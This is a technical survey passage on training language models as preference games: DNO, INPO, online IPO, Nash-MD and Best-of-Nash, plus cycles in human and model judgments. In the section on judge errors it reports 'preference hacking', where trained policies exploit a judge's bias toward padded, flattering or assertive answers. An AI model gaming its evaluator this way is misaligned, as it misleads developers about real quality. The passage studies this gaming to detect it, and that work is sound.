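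-log σ(β log(π(w)/μ(w)) - β log(π(l)/μ(l))),

where w is the winning text and l the losing one.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to win rates. It computes log(π(y)/π_t(y)) for two texts, y₁ and y₂, divides the difference by η, and applies the logistic function σ to get a predicted preference. The target for this prediction is σ(P(y₁ ≻ π_t) - P(y₂ ≻ π_t)). Matching the target on every pair reproduces the multiplicative-weights update exactly without computing Z_t, but the developer still has to estimate the win rates.

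The version of DNO used in practice departs further from the theory. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) documents this in an independent reimplementation. In each round, the model writes five answers to a prompt. A stronger model, the teacher, scores these and its own answer from 0 to 6 in a single query. The developer keeps pairs whose scores differ enough, usually by at least two points, and trains on them with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy. The developer also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds without rescoring them.

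This changes the algorithm in two ways. First, the DPO loss uses a target preference of 100%. Win rates differ by at most 1, so without rescaling, the target in the theory can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%. The theory allows the developer to bring the target close to 100% by rescaling the payoffs and β together, but as Tsai and colleagues point out, a large gap on a 0–6 scale need not correspond to a large gap in win rates. Second, a target of exactly 100% has no finite solution. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, so the length of training, rather than η, limits how far the policy moves.

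The practical version also replaces win rates with scores from the teacher. An answer's win rate changes with the policy, which lets training respond to a cycle. If the teacher would give an answer the same score whatever else is in the query, the practical version maximises that score and has the same problem with cycles as an ordinary reward model.

### Removing the win rate as well

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, needs neither Z_t nor an estimate of any win rate. It aims for a mirror-descent step on the penalised game, π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), where m is the geometric mixture of π_t and μ. Define

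D(y, y′) = log(π(y)/m(y)) - log(π(y′)/m(y′)).

The exact update makes D(y, y′) equal to η[P(y ≻ π_t) - P(y′ ≻ π_t)]. INPO replaces the difference in win rates with a single verdict s, which is 1/2 if y wins and -1/2 if y′ wins, and minimises

[D(y, y′) - ηs]²,

averaged over pairs drawn independently from π_t.

Replacing the difference in true win rates with the verdict changes the average loss only by a constant, so the same policy minimizes both losses. If we write D(y, y′) as g(y) - g(y′) and expand the square, the policy being trained appears only in D² and in the product of D with the target. With the true win rates, the average of D × [P(y ≻ π_t) - P(y′ ≻ π_t)] is twice the average of g(y)[P(y ≻ π_t) - 1/2], because the average win rate is 1/2. With the verdict, the average of D × s is the same, because s averages P(y ≻ y′) - 1/2 for each pair and changes sign when the texts swap places.

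This works even though the verdict on an individual pair can favour the output with the lower win rate against the policy. In the three-output example with equal probabilities, A beats B 60% of the time, so the average verdict for that pair is 0.1 in favour of A. But A's win rate against the policy is 46.7%, and B's is 56.7%. Least squares gives each output the average of its verdicts against all three outputs, including a tie with itself. That is (0.1 - 0.2)/3 = -0.033 for A and (-0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.067 for B. The difference is 0.1 in B's favour, which matches the difference in win rates.

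The mixture's normalising constant cancels along with Z_t, so INPO doesn't need Nash-MD's token-by-token approximation. However, the proof requires both texts to be independent samples from π_t. A developer who samples several texts and trains only on the best and worst doesn't get the exact update, because the selection changes the average verdict.

DPO's logistic loss has the same property only approximately, and its steps can be very large. Suppose the developer draws both texts from π_t, uses π_t as the reference policy and trains until the loss reaches its minimum. The log-probability of each text then changes by its Bradley-Terry score divided by β, apart from a shared constant. When preferences are close to 50%, differences in score are about four times the differences in win rate, so the round amounts to a multiplicative-weights step with η = 4/β. Tsai and colleagues use β = 0.1,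 which would make η about 40. In the three-output example, B's score is ln 1.5 higher than the others', so one such round multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raises B's probability from 33% to 97%. Steps this large would produce the jumps that iterative DPO made in COMAL's synthetic test. Actual runs change the probabilities less because they usually stop long before the minimum; Tsai and colleagues make one pass over the data in each round.

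### Why online IPO is self-play

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, uses a similar squared loss with the reference policy μ in place of the mixture:

[log(π(y)/μ(y)) - log(π(y′)/μ(y′)) - s/τ]².

The loss was originally designed for learning from a fixed dataset. If a fixed policy ν generated both texts in every pair, minimising the loss gives π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ), which is the best reply to ν under the KL penalty. This is not yet self-play, because the opponent ν never changes.

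In the online version, which Calandriello and colleagues introduced in 2024, the current policy writes both texts afresh for every gradient step. The gradient of the loss is then the average of

2[log(π(y)/μ(y)) - log(π(y′)/μ(y′)) - s/τ] [∇log π(y) - ∇log π(y′)].

Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both brackets, so the two halves of the second bracket contribute equally, and the developer can keep ∇log π(y) alone and double the result. Averaging over y′ turns s into P(y ≻ π) - 1/2 and turns the second logarithm into a constant. Constants don't affect the average gradient, because ∇log π(y) averages zero. What remains is

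-(4/τ) × the average of ∇log π(y) [P(y ≻ π) - 1/2 - τ log(π(y)/μ(y))].

Gradient descent on this loss therefore moves the weights in the same direction as Nash-MD's policy gradient when the opponent is the current policy. For a table, the regularised equilibrium is the only policy that gives every output positive probability and makes this gradient zero. Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does.

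The equivalence depends on fresh samples. If the developer instead collects a large batch from the current policy, trains to the minimum of the loss with μ unchanged, and repeats, each round finds the best reply to the previous policy under the penalty. In the three-output example with equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.05, the policy outputs B 79% of the time after the first round, A 67% after the second, C 49% after the third and B 64% after the fourth, and it never settles. The online version, with the same penalty and small enough steps, spirals in to the regularised equilibrium.

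### Samples and judge calls

The table gives the minimum cost of using one prompt once. Asking the judge in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

| Method | Texts sampled | Judge calls | Normalising constant | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD policy gradient | 2, one from the mixture | 1 | not needed | one sampled opponent |
| SPPO with K samples | K | K(K - 1)/2, or 10 for K = 5 | replaced by η/2 | average over K - 1 opponents |
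| DNO, exact loss, with K samples | K | K(K - 1)/2 | cancels | average over K - 1 opponents |
| DNO in practice | 5, plus 1 from the teacher | 1 query that scores all six | cancels | replaced by the teacher's scores |
| INPO | 2 | 1 | cancels | replaced by one verdict |
| Online IPO | 2 | 1 | cancels | replaced by one verdict |

The best choice depends on whether generating texts or judging them takes more resources. Comparing all pairs of five texts gives ten verdicts, four times as many per text as comparing texts in separate pairs. This suits a small judge, such as the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that Wu and colleagues used. With 60,000 prompts and five samples per prompt, SPPO needs 600,000 comparisons, while INPO needs 60,000. When people judge the texts, methods that need only one verdict per prompt are far more practical.

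Tsai and colleagues reported the resources used in a complete run of practical DNO. They divided 63,967 prompts among three rounds and made about 126,000 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o, half to write the teacher's answers and half to score answers. The run took 35 to 45 hours, using four A100 graphics processors for generation and training. Scoring six answers together takes one call, while comparing every pair would take 15. However, some replies had missing scores or inconsistent numbering, and Tsai and colleagues had to discard the unusable ones.

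### Which guarantees survive

Most of the convergence proofs assume that each round computes its update exactly, including the theorems for Nash-MD and INPO and the results for SPPO and DNO that follow from multiplicative weights. The theorems for *Magnetic Preference Optimization* and COMAL relax this assumption only slightly. A network that takes a few gradient steps on sampled texts does not satisfy the assumptions of any of these proofs.

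The guarantees for SPPO and DNO also apply to the equal mixture of all rounds' policies, but developers normally keep only one checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues say they don't evaluate the mixture in any of their experiments. A developer could easily keep three checkpoints and pick one at random for each answer, but the guarantee is uninformative after so few rounds. For texts of 100 tokens, the earlier bound for multiplicative weights says exploitability is at most 27 after three rounds, when it can never exceed 1.

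Approximate training is a problem because small errors can make the average policy much more exploitable. Suppose that in every round, the change in each text's log-probability is within e of the correct change. The policies then follow multiplicative weights with payoffs that are wrong by at most e/η, in units of C, and the exploitability of their average rises by up to about 2e/η. With η = 0.1, errors of 0.01 could add 0.2. The error limit must also hold for texts that nobody sampled, because an opponent might submit one. A low training loss shows only that the errors are small on average over the sampled texts.

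Rosset and colleagues' theorem for DNO bounds the distance between the learned policy and the exact update. The bound depends on the amount of data, the size of the policy class and a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the sampled texts cover the ones that matter. It assumes that the network can represent the exact update, and it is useful only if the coefficient is small. Tsai and colleagues note that neither condition is guaranteed for a neural network. The exact update never loses on average to the previous policy, but this is a weak guarantee when preferences are cyclic. In the three-output example, each multiplicative-weights update beats the policy before it, even as the policies move away from equilibrium.

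Even with perfect gradients, training might not reach an equilibrium. The set of policies a network can represent is not convex, since it may leave out mixtures of its members, so it may contain no equilibrium. For instance, if a network could only represent policies that always give the same output, none of them would be unbeatable in the three-output game.

Training can also stop at a policy that is not an equilibrium. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, the length of its answers. If judges prefer 50 words to any slightly different length but prefer 500 words to 50, the gradient at 50 words is zero and training stops there. The usual proofs for tables rule this out because a policy can always move a little probability directly to the better answer. But every change to a network's weights affects many texts at once, and the network may have to produce worse answers before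 it reaches the better one.

The general problem is also formally hard. In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied constrained min-max problems, in which one player minimises and the other maximises a smooth function that need not be convex or concave. They proved that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and no efficient algorithm is known for that. However, their constraints can link the two players' choices, whereas players in the preference game choose their weights separately. The result also concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee for non-convex games but does not show that training a particular language model must fail.

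The result of Tiapkin and colleagues comes closest to covering networks, but its assumptions remain unverified for large language models.

### Solving the game when the model answers

A developer can avoid training altogether by sampling a small set of answers and solving the game among them. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose an algorithm called Best-of-Nash, which has four steps:

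1. Draw N answers to the prompt from an existing model.
2. Have a preference model compare every pair.
3. Compute the equilibrium of the resulting N × N table by linear programming.
4. Draw the final answer from the equilibrium mixture.

The table is small enough for exact calculation, and the developer needs no access to the model's weights. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates on the same table and returns their average. It needs the same number of comparisons but less computation afterwards when N is large.

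The usual alternative, best-of-N sampling, returns the answer with the highest score. Best-of-Nash is less sensitive to how often the model writes each answer. Suppose the model in the earlier colour example writes red, blue and green equally often. Picking the answer with the highest average win rate gives red, while Best-of-Nash gives blue, the Condorcet winner.

Hosseini and colleagues bound the exploitability of Best-of-Nash by 3εC when N is at least 4C ln(2/ε). Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of the model's answers, and C, which is unrelated to the comparison function, is the inverse of the probability of the model's rarest possible answer. With three equally likely answers and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 and requires 64 samples. With a thousand equally likely answers and the same ε, the bound is 30, which is too large to be informative. Since C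 is at least the number of possible answers, the guarantee's requirements cannot be met in practice for ordinary text.

They also prove that no method can do better than a constant multiple of εC in the worst case. Suppose the preference model predicts that one answer narrowly beats all the others, but is wrong about one of those comparisons. With K equally likely answers, this error affects only two of the K² ordered pairs, so it barely changes the average error, but it may change which answer is best. An algorithm that uses only the model's predictions can't detect the error. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a preference model identifies the equilibrium.

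The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. Hosseini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model. They set N = 64 and used 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen answers with reference answers from the dataset, in both orders. The table gives the win rate, counting a draw as half a win. "Highest average" picks the answer with the best average win rate against the other 63.

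| Dataset | No selection | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Selection clearly helps, but there is little evidence that computing an equilibrium does. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the three selection methods differ by at most 3.1 points. One reason is that the methods should usually choose the same answer. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of the samples of 64 answers, the answer with the highest average also beat every other answer. The equilibrium can make a difference only in the remaining samples, where either no answer beat all the others or the one that did lacked the highest average.

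Another test compared a preference model with a reward model trained from the same base model on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. When choosing among 128 answers, Best-of-Nash won 68.0% of the time, best-of-N with the reward model won 64.0%, and a random answer won 47.0%. The 4-point difference between the two methods could come from the preference model's accuracy as well as from the equilibrium.

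Best-of-Nash also did better than training in one small experiment. With Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba, one pass of Nash-MD training raised the win rate on HelpSteer2 from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. But the trained model writes one answer per prompt, while the other two methods each sample 64 answers and compare 2,016 pairs. On 30 prompts, each of them uses as many comparisons as INPO needs for one pass over 60,000 training prompts.

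Sampling also tends to miss answers that the model rarely writes. If the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 64 contains it only 0.6% of the time. Training can raise that probability over many rounds, as long as the answer appears in the samples often enough to win some comparisons, or the network learns from similar answers that do.

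## Where the comparisons come from and how often they are cyclic

All the training methods above need values of C(a, b), and the quality of those values limits the quality of the policy. The values can come from people, a preference model or a prompted language model. The source also affects how often the comparisons form cycles, and therefore how much the game can improve on a reward model.

### Preference models and prompted judges

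A preference model usually starts as a language model. Munos and colleagues gave theirs a text and two summaries and told it to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. They passed a single number from the model's output layer through the logistic function to get a probability. They then trained the model to minimise the average of -log P(w ≻ l) over pairs in which people had preferred w to l. If 70% of people prefer the first summary in a pair, this loss is smallest when the model predicts 70%, so a well-fitted model estimates what share of people prefer each summary, as well as which one the majority prefers.

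The training set contained 92,820 comparisons. On test pairs where the human raters were confident, a preference model with 3 billion parameters was right about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size about 76%. The difference is small, but accuracy on individual pairs is a weak test for cycles, because a model that scores each output on its own can still get two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

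A prompted judge needs no fitting. The developer shows a general-purpose language model the prompt and both answers and asks which is better. The developer can sample a verdict or read the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) does. The probabilities give a graded payoff from one call, although a 70% probability from the judge need not mean that 70% of people would agree.

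Both kinds of judge are sensitive to the order of the answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the architecture. A language model reads from left to right, so the first answer can influence how it processes the second, but not the reverse. Developers shuffle the order in the training data, but according to the paper the predictions remain highly asymmetric.

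Order effects can create a cycle among equally good answers. Suppose the judge always picks whichever answer comes first. If the developer presents A before B, B before C and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts produces three ties instead. Averaging also makes the comparisons antisymmetric, which the self-play proofs require.

Averaging the judge's preferences over both answer orders pulls payoffs towards zero. If the judge would prefer an answer 73% of the time without any order effect, a strong preference for the first position might raise this to 88% when the answer comes first and lower it to 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, so the judge still prefers the same answer, but the margin is smaller and takes more comparisons to measure.

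### Dependence on the pairs collected

A reward model's ranking can change with the pairs the developer compares, as the three-output example showed. Munos and colleagues prove that if a policy π generates both outputs in each pair, the fitted Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts every output's average win rate against π, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

If π changes, the averages change and so do the reward model's scores. A developer who alternates between training and collecting new comparisons therefore needs a new reward model each round. An ideal preference model predicts each pair separately and does not depend on π, so the developer can keep it and add data.

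With finite data, the difference is one of degree. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a learned preference model is more accurate where its training data contains more comparisons, but they still expect it to depend much less on the policy that produced the data.

### A model that can represent cycles

A preference model that reads both answers together can represent cycles, but it has to process every pair. Comparing 64 answers takes 2,016 calls, or 4,032 in both orders. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues needs only 64 calls, because it reads each answer once and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers, instead of a single score.

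In the simplest version each answer a becomes a point (a₁, a₂) in the plane. The log-odds that a beats b are then

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ - a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns them into a probability. Swapping a and b reverses the sign, so the model is antisymmetric by construction and needs no averaging over orders. Geometrically, s(a, b) is the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle from a to b. An answer therefore beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it, and three answers spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If A, B and C lie at distances of 0.53, 0.88 and 1.83, the model reproduces the three-output example, with wins of 60%, 80% and 70%.

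The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second coordinate is 1 for every answer, so s(a, b) reduces to a₁ - b₁, a difference of scores.

Larger embeddings use several such planes and add up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that k planes are enough to represent any antisymmetric pattern of preferences among k answers. A model of fixed size therefore isn't guaranteed to fit every pattern among all possible texts. On a test set built to contain cyclic preferences, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. Because the cycles were included by design, this result doesn't show how common they are in real data.

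### Cycles in people's choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles designed to produce cycles. Across five gambles, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so people may choose the larger prize. The difference in odds is obvious between the first and last gambles, so they may choose the safer one.

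Tversky selected 8 of 18 students whose early choices leaned toward the predicted cycle and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight produced the cycle. However, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a stricter test and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one participant. Because Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to favour cycles, his experiment is evidence that a person can have cyclic preferences, but not of how common they are.

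Kenneth May's experiment of 1954 covers individuals and groups together. He asked 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners:

- X was very intelligent, plain and well off.
- Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor.
- Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

The group preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. The equilibrium policy for these votes plays X 72% of the time, Z 22% and Y 6%.

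Seventeen of the students, or 27%, had cyclic preferences themselves, all in the same direction as the group. A student who picks whichever partner is better on two of the three qualities gets this cycle. Without these 17 students, the group's cycle disappears. Y beats X by 23 votes to 22 and Z by 40 to 5, and X beats Z by 29 to 16. So the group's cycle came from individuals who combined several criteria, and not only from disagreement between people with consistent preferences.

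The direction of the cycles also helps distinguish real cycles from careless answers. If a person has consistent scores and makes random errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the two possible directions of a cycle are equally likely. The chance that 17 such cycles all go in the same direction is 1 in 65,536.

Disagreement among people is also enough to produce cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that under a probabilistic model of people's preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. Such results depend heavily on the model. In the simplest model, where every ranking is equally likely, a large population has no Condorcet winner 8.8% of the time with three outputs and 17.6% with four. But if 5% of people share one ranking and the rest choose at random, majority preferences in a large enough population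 match the shared ranking, so there are no cycles.

If a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always plays it, even when there is a cycle somewhere among thousands of other outputs. The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner is therefore more useful to a developer than the share with a cycle.

### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Xu and colleagues measured cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers to varied instructions. They took three chatbots at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three answers were inconsistent. They averaged each comparison over four calls to the judge, two for each order of the answers.

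| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| first much better than second, second much better than third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| first much better than second, second and third similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| first and second similar, second much better than third | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| all three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that chose at random for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and had the most trouble when the chatbots were about equally good. Both judges date from 2023, and current models may do better. But self-play training makes the judge's task harder, because the policy's answers become more similar in quality.

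Position bias was an important cause but not the only one. For the stronger judge, averaging both orders reduced its effect by 17% to 44% compared with picking an order at random. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that six different prompt templates had brought only limited improvement, and proposes filtering a judge's training data instead.

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 chatbots when they averaged over all instructions. This is more reassuring for ranking chatbots than for training one, because an average can hide cycles on many individual instructions.

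In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles among answers from a single model, which is closer to what happens in training. They sampled answers to 100 held-out prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Qwen3-14B compare them. The judge either gave one overall verdict based on a whole checklist of criteria or compared the answers on each criterion separately. Judging each criterion separately produced fewer cycles and more often yielded a Condorcet winner, but both methods often produced cycles when there were enough answers per prompt.

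A prompt with more sampled answers can have more cycles. Eight answers contain 56 groups of three. If these groups were cyclic at the rates for GPT-4-Turbo, 4% to 8.5%, a typical prompt would have between two and five cycles.

The improvement from separate criteria is consistent with May's experiment, where students combined three qualities into one choice. But the measurement covers each criterion separately, and the developer still has to combine them. Deciding by a majority of criteria can produce a cycle even when each criterion is consistent, just as majority voting can with consistent voters.

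A cycle in one language model's verdicts is not a disagreement between people, so a mixed policy has no divided population to serve. Some of these cycles are just sampling noise. Suppose a judge's true preferences are consistent, with A beating B 60% of the time, B beating C 60% and A beating C 69%. If the developer takes one verdict per pair, 22% of such triples will look cyclic. If the developer takes the majority of 101 verdicts per pair, fewer than 0.1% will. Xu and colleagues set their judge's sampling temperature to zero, which makes its replies nearly deterministic, so repeating the comparisons would remove few of the cycles they found. Those cycles reflect stable inconsistencies in the judge, and a learner will treat them as part of the game.

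### Learning the payoffs while playing

The convergence rates in earlier sections mostly assume that the learner knows C. If it has to learn C from comparisons, it must also choose which ones to request. The simplest version of this problem is the duelling bandit, which Yisong Yue and colleagues analysed in 2012. In each round the learner picks two of K options and sees only which one wins. Its regret is the total amount by which its choices lose to the best option.

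Yue and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to (K/ε) log T, where T is the number of rounds and ε is the best option's margin over the next best. The algorithm is efficient because it can discard an option after a clear loss. This is safe only because they assume a consistent order: if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least as much. Cycles violate this assumption. In the three-output example, a learner that discarded A after it lost to C would eliminate the output that the equilibrium policy plays most. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues later dropped the assumption and targeted the von Neumann winner instead.

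A fixed dataset can also lack the comparisons needed to tell whether preferences are cyclic. Suppose it contains many comparisons showing that A beats B and that B beats C, but none between A and C. Every output appears in the data, and a reward model would predict that A beats C. If that is right, the equilibrium policy always plays A, but if C beats A 70% of the time, the policy mixes all three. More data on the first two pairs would not show which case is true.

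Qiwen Cui and Simon Du showed in 2022 that this holds for two-player zero-sum games in general. Data that cover the best policy can be enough for a single learner with a fixed reward, but in a game the data have to cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent, because the learner must establish that none of them beats it.

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't automatically fill these gaps, since most methods compare only what the current policy already writes. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be very costly for INPO, which fits a squared loss to single verdicts. They construct a game in which INPO stays far from equilibrium, with probability at least 1 - δ, as long as

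4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples per round and τ is the strength of the KL penalty, in units of P. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this covers every run of up to about 900 million samples. With τ = 0.05 it covers almost none.

Learning is harder with a weak penalty because a text that the reference policy almost never writes can dominate the regularised equilibrium. The learner must sample that text before it can discover this.

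Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer. In each round, the explorer looks for outputs on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative, given the existing data. The learner then compares these outputs with its own. An extra loss term keeps each new policy close to the last. Regret then grows roughly as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/τ. The theorem still requires a lot of data, because the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³, which adds up to about 26 million over 100 rounds. Choosing the explorer also requires searching over all available policies.

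The version tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct replaces that search with an approximation that takes less computation. Its best setting won 47.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length, compared with 45.8% for INPO's best setting and 28.6% for the original model. With the penalty cut to a quarter and the steps made eight times larger, INPO fell from 45.8% to 26.8%, while the new method rose from 44.3% to 47.9%.

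These results support the method's stability more than its exploration. The extra loss term limits the size of each step, which could explain the difference by itself. The comparisons also came from a reward model, so they contained no cycles. INPO improved on the original model with τ = 0.0025, where the worst-case bound exceeds 10⁴⁰ samples, so the game in the proof is evidently not typical of chat prompts.

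### When the judge is wrong

An equilibrium policy is unbeatable only according to the judge that supplied C. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a padded version of it 60% of the time, a payoff of 0.2 for the short answer, but the judge's bias toward length adds 0.3 to the padded answer's payoff. The judge then prefers the padded answer 55% of the time. If these are the only two answers, this moderate bias changes the equilibrium policy from always giving the short answer to always giving the padded one, which most people like less.

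Self-play cannot correct a judge's bias toward padded answers, since the same judge decides every comparison. The policy and its opponent both learn to pad, so the win rate stays at 50%. A league of past policies has the same weakness. An exploiter trained to beat the current policy would find outputs the judge prefers even more, such as ones with more padding. The KL penalty slows the process by discouraging unusual outputs, but it doesn't identify which changes are mistakes.

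If the judge's payoff for every pair is within ε of the true payoff, no opponent can gain more than ε in the true game against the equilibrium policy for the judge's payoffs. A low average error does not guarantee this, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates, even if those outputs were rare in the data used to test the judge. A learner could find outputs like the assertive and flattering rewrites that reversed about a third of the direct comparisons in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues.

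Munos and colleagues scored their summarising models with both the preference model used in training and a much larger judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large. The self-play policy beat the RLHF policy 74.1% of the time according to the preference model, but 48.9% of the time according to PaLM 2 Large, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The first figure also includes the KL penalties, which the second leaves out, so errors in the preference model may not explain the whole gap.

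A policy trained only to beat the original model was suspected of "preference hacking". PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the original model's 94% of the time, but preferred them to the self-play policy's only 21% of the time. The policy had apparently learned to produce summaries that the preference model would favor over those of one particular opponent.

Evidence is mixed on whether learners exploit answer length. *Back to Blackwell* tested a version of its method trained on a single overall verdict per pair. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate on AlpacaEval hardly changed, from 24.1% to 24.7%, but the length-controlled rate, which adjusts for differences in length, fell from 12.8% to 7.4%. This suggests that greater length was making up for lower quality. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same method raised the win rate from 37.1% to 55.3% and the length-controlled rate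 from 25.3% to 38.2%, so a learner does not always exploit length.

A developer can detect such errors only with judgments from outside the training game, preferably from people who compare the current policy's outputs with those of an earlier one. One hundred human comparisons are enough to detect large errors, because the standard error is then at most 5 points, small enough to distinguish a true win rate of 74% from one of 49%.

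## What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have trained language models with most of these methods and tested whether people, or other language models acting as judges, prefer their responses. Scores have mostly improved, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from framing training as a game.

### Summaries judged by a second model

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and had PaLM 2 Large compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. They mainly varied the weight of the starting model in the mixture that served as the opponent, where 0 is pure self-play and 1 means always playing against the starting model.

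| Weight of the starting model | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Training against a nearly fixed opponent clearly worked badly. The evidence that a small weight is better than none is weaker than the best result suggests. The win rate against RLHF falls by eight points between weights of 0.125 and 0.25, then rises by four. Both changes exceed the 2.3-point margin of error, but each weight had only one policy, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of this.

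Munos and colleagues did not present the experiment as a fair comparison with RLHF. The game methods learned from a preference model and RLHF learned from a reward model, and the quality of those models affects the outcome. The researchers also used the same settings for all the game methods instead of tuning each one.

### Chatbot benchmarks in 2024

Later work moved to general instructions and adopted AlpacaEval 2.0 as its main test. In the standard version of the test, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against answers that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. Most papers report the length-controlled win rate because rankings based on it correlate strongly with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots.

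*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes how Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a small preference model called PairRM as the judge. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.5%. Rosset and colleagues reached 33% with DNO and a model of the same size, using six rounds of training and about ten times as many prompts as in their smaller runs. In that run, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, and was also the opponent in the test.

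*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison for INPO. Every method started from the same Llama 3 8B model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. INPO trained for three rounds, with new prompts in each. Either a reward model or a preference model provided the training comparisons between answers. Besides AlpacaEval, the table includes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with those of an older GPT-4.

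| Method | Source of comparisons | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO is much larger than the sampling error, which is at most about two points per model. Training did not noticeably damage other abilities. The average score on six academic benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0, mostly because of gains in truthfulness and school mathematics. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 30.2 to 28.9.

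In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt, ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. This procedure differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem, whose proof requires training on two independent samples from the current policy.

Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference policy lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.2 points with the reward model and by 1.0 with the preference model. Scores fell on all three benchmarks, but each difference is about the size of the sampling error. In theory, the penalty is meant to stop the policy from cycling over many updates, which matters less in a run of three rounds.

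### Optimistic, regularised and image-generating variants

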